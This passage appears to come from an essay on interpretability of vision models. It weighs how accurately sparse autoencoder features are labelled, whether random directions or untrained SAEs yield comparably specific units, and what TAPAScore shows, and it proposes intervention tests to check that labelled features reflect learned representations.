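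Finding what makes a feature fire doesn't by itself produce an accurate label. Han and colleagues call the pill feature "Despair" but report that it fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. If so, "spilled pills and a frowning face" is more accurate, because "despair" implies that the feature would also fire for someone crying at a funeral. Photographs of despair without pills would show whether the feature needs the pills.

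### The best reply to the random controls

Defenders of feature labels can answer that a label is a hypothesis to test, and that its truth doesn't depend on the SAE's score on a general measure. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents SAEs as a source of testable hypotheses about a vision model. Stevens and colleagues' evidence for their "Brazil" feature, for example, holds regardless of how well a random SAE scores.

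The same reply applies to the finding that sparsity produces specific units without a learned dictionary. If a feature with a random direction responds only to tabbies, "tabby" correctly describes what activates it, and a short, accurate label is useful whether or not the direction was learned.

This is a good defense of individual labels as claims about inputs, but a weaker one if the labels are supposed to name things the network has learned to represent. A random direction can separate tabbies from other images because tabbies look alike, even if the network never uses that direction. To support the stronger claim that a label names something learned, researchers need to show that trained features do something random ones don't.

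TAPAScore is the best evidence so far that they do, because it fell to near zero for the untrained SAE and for random activations. But the concepts in that test came from human annotations, and the matching step chose the features that fit them best. A labeler has to name whatever features the SAE contains, including the thousands that match no annotation. Researchers could extend the test to those labels by removing the labeled object from images that activate a feature and adding it to images that don't.
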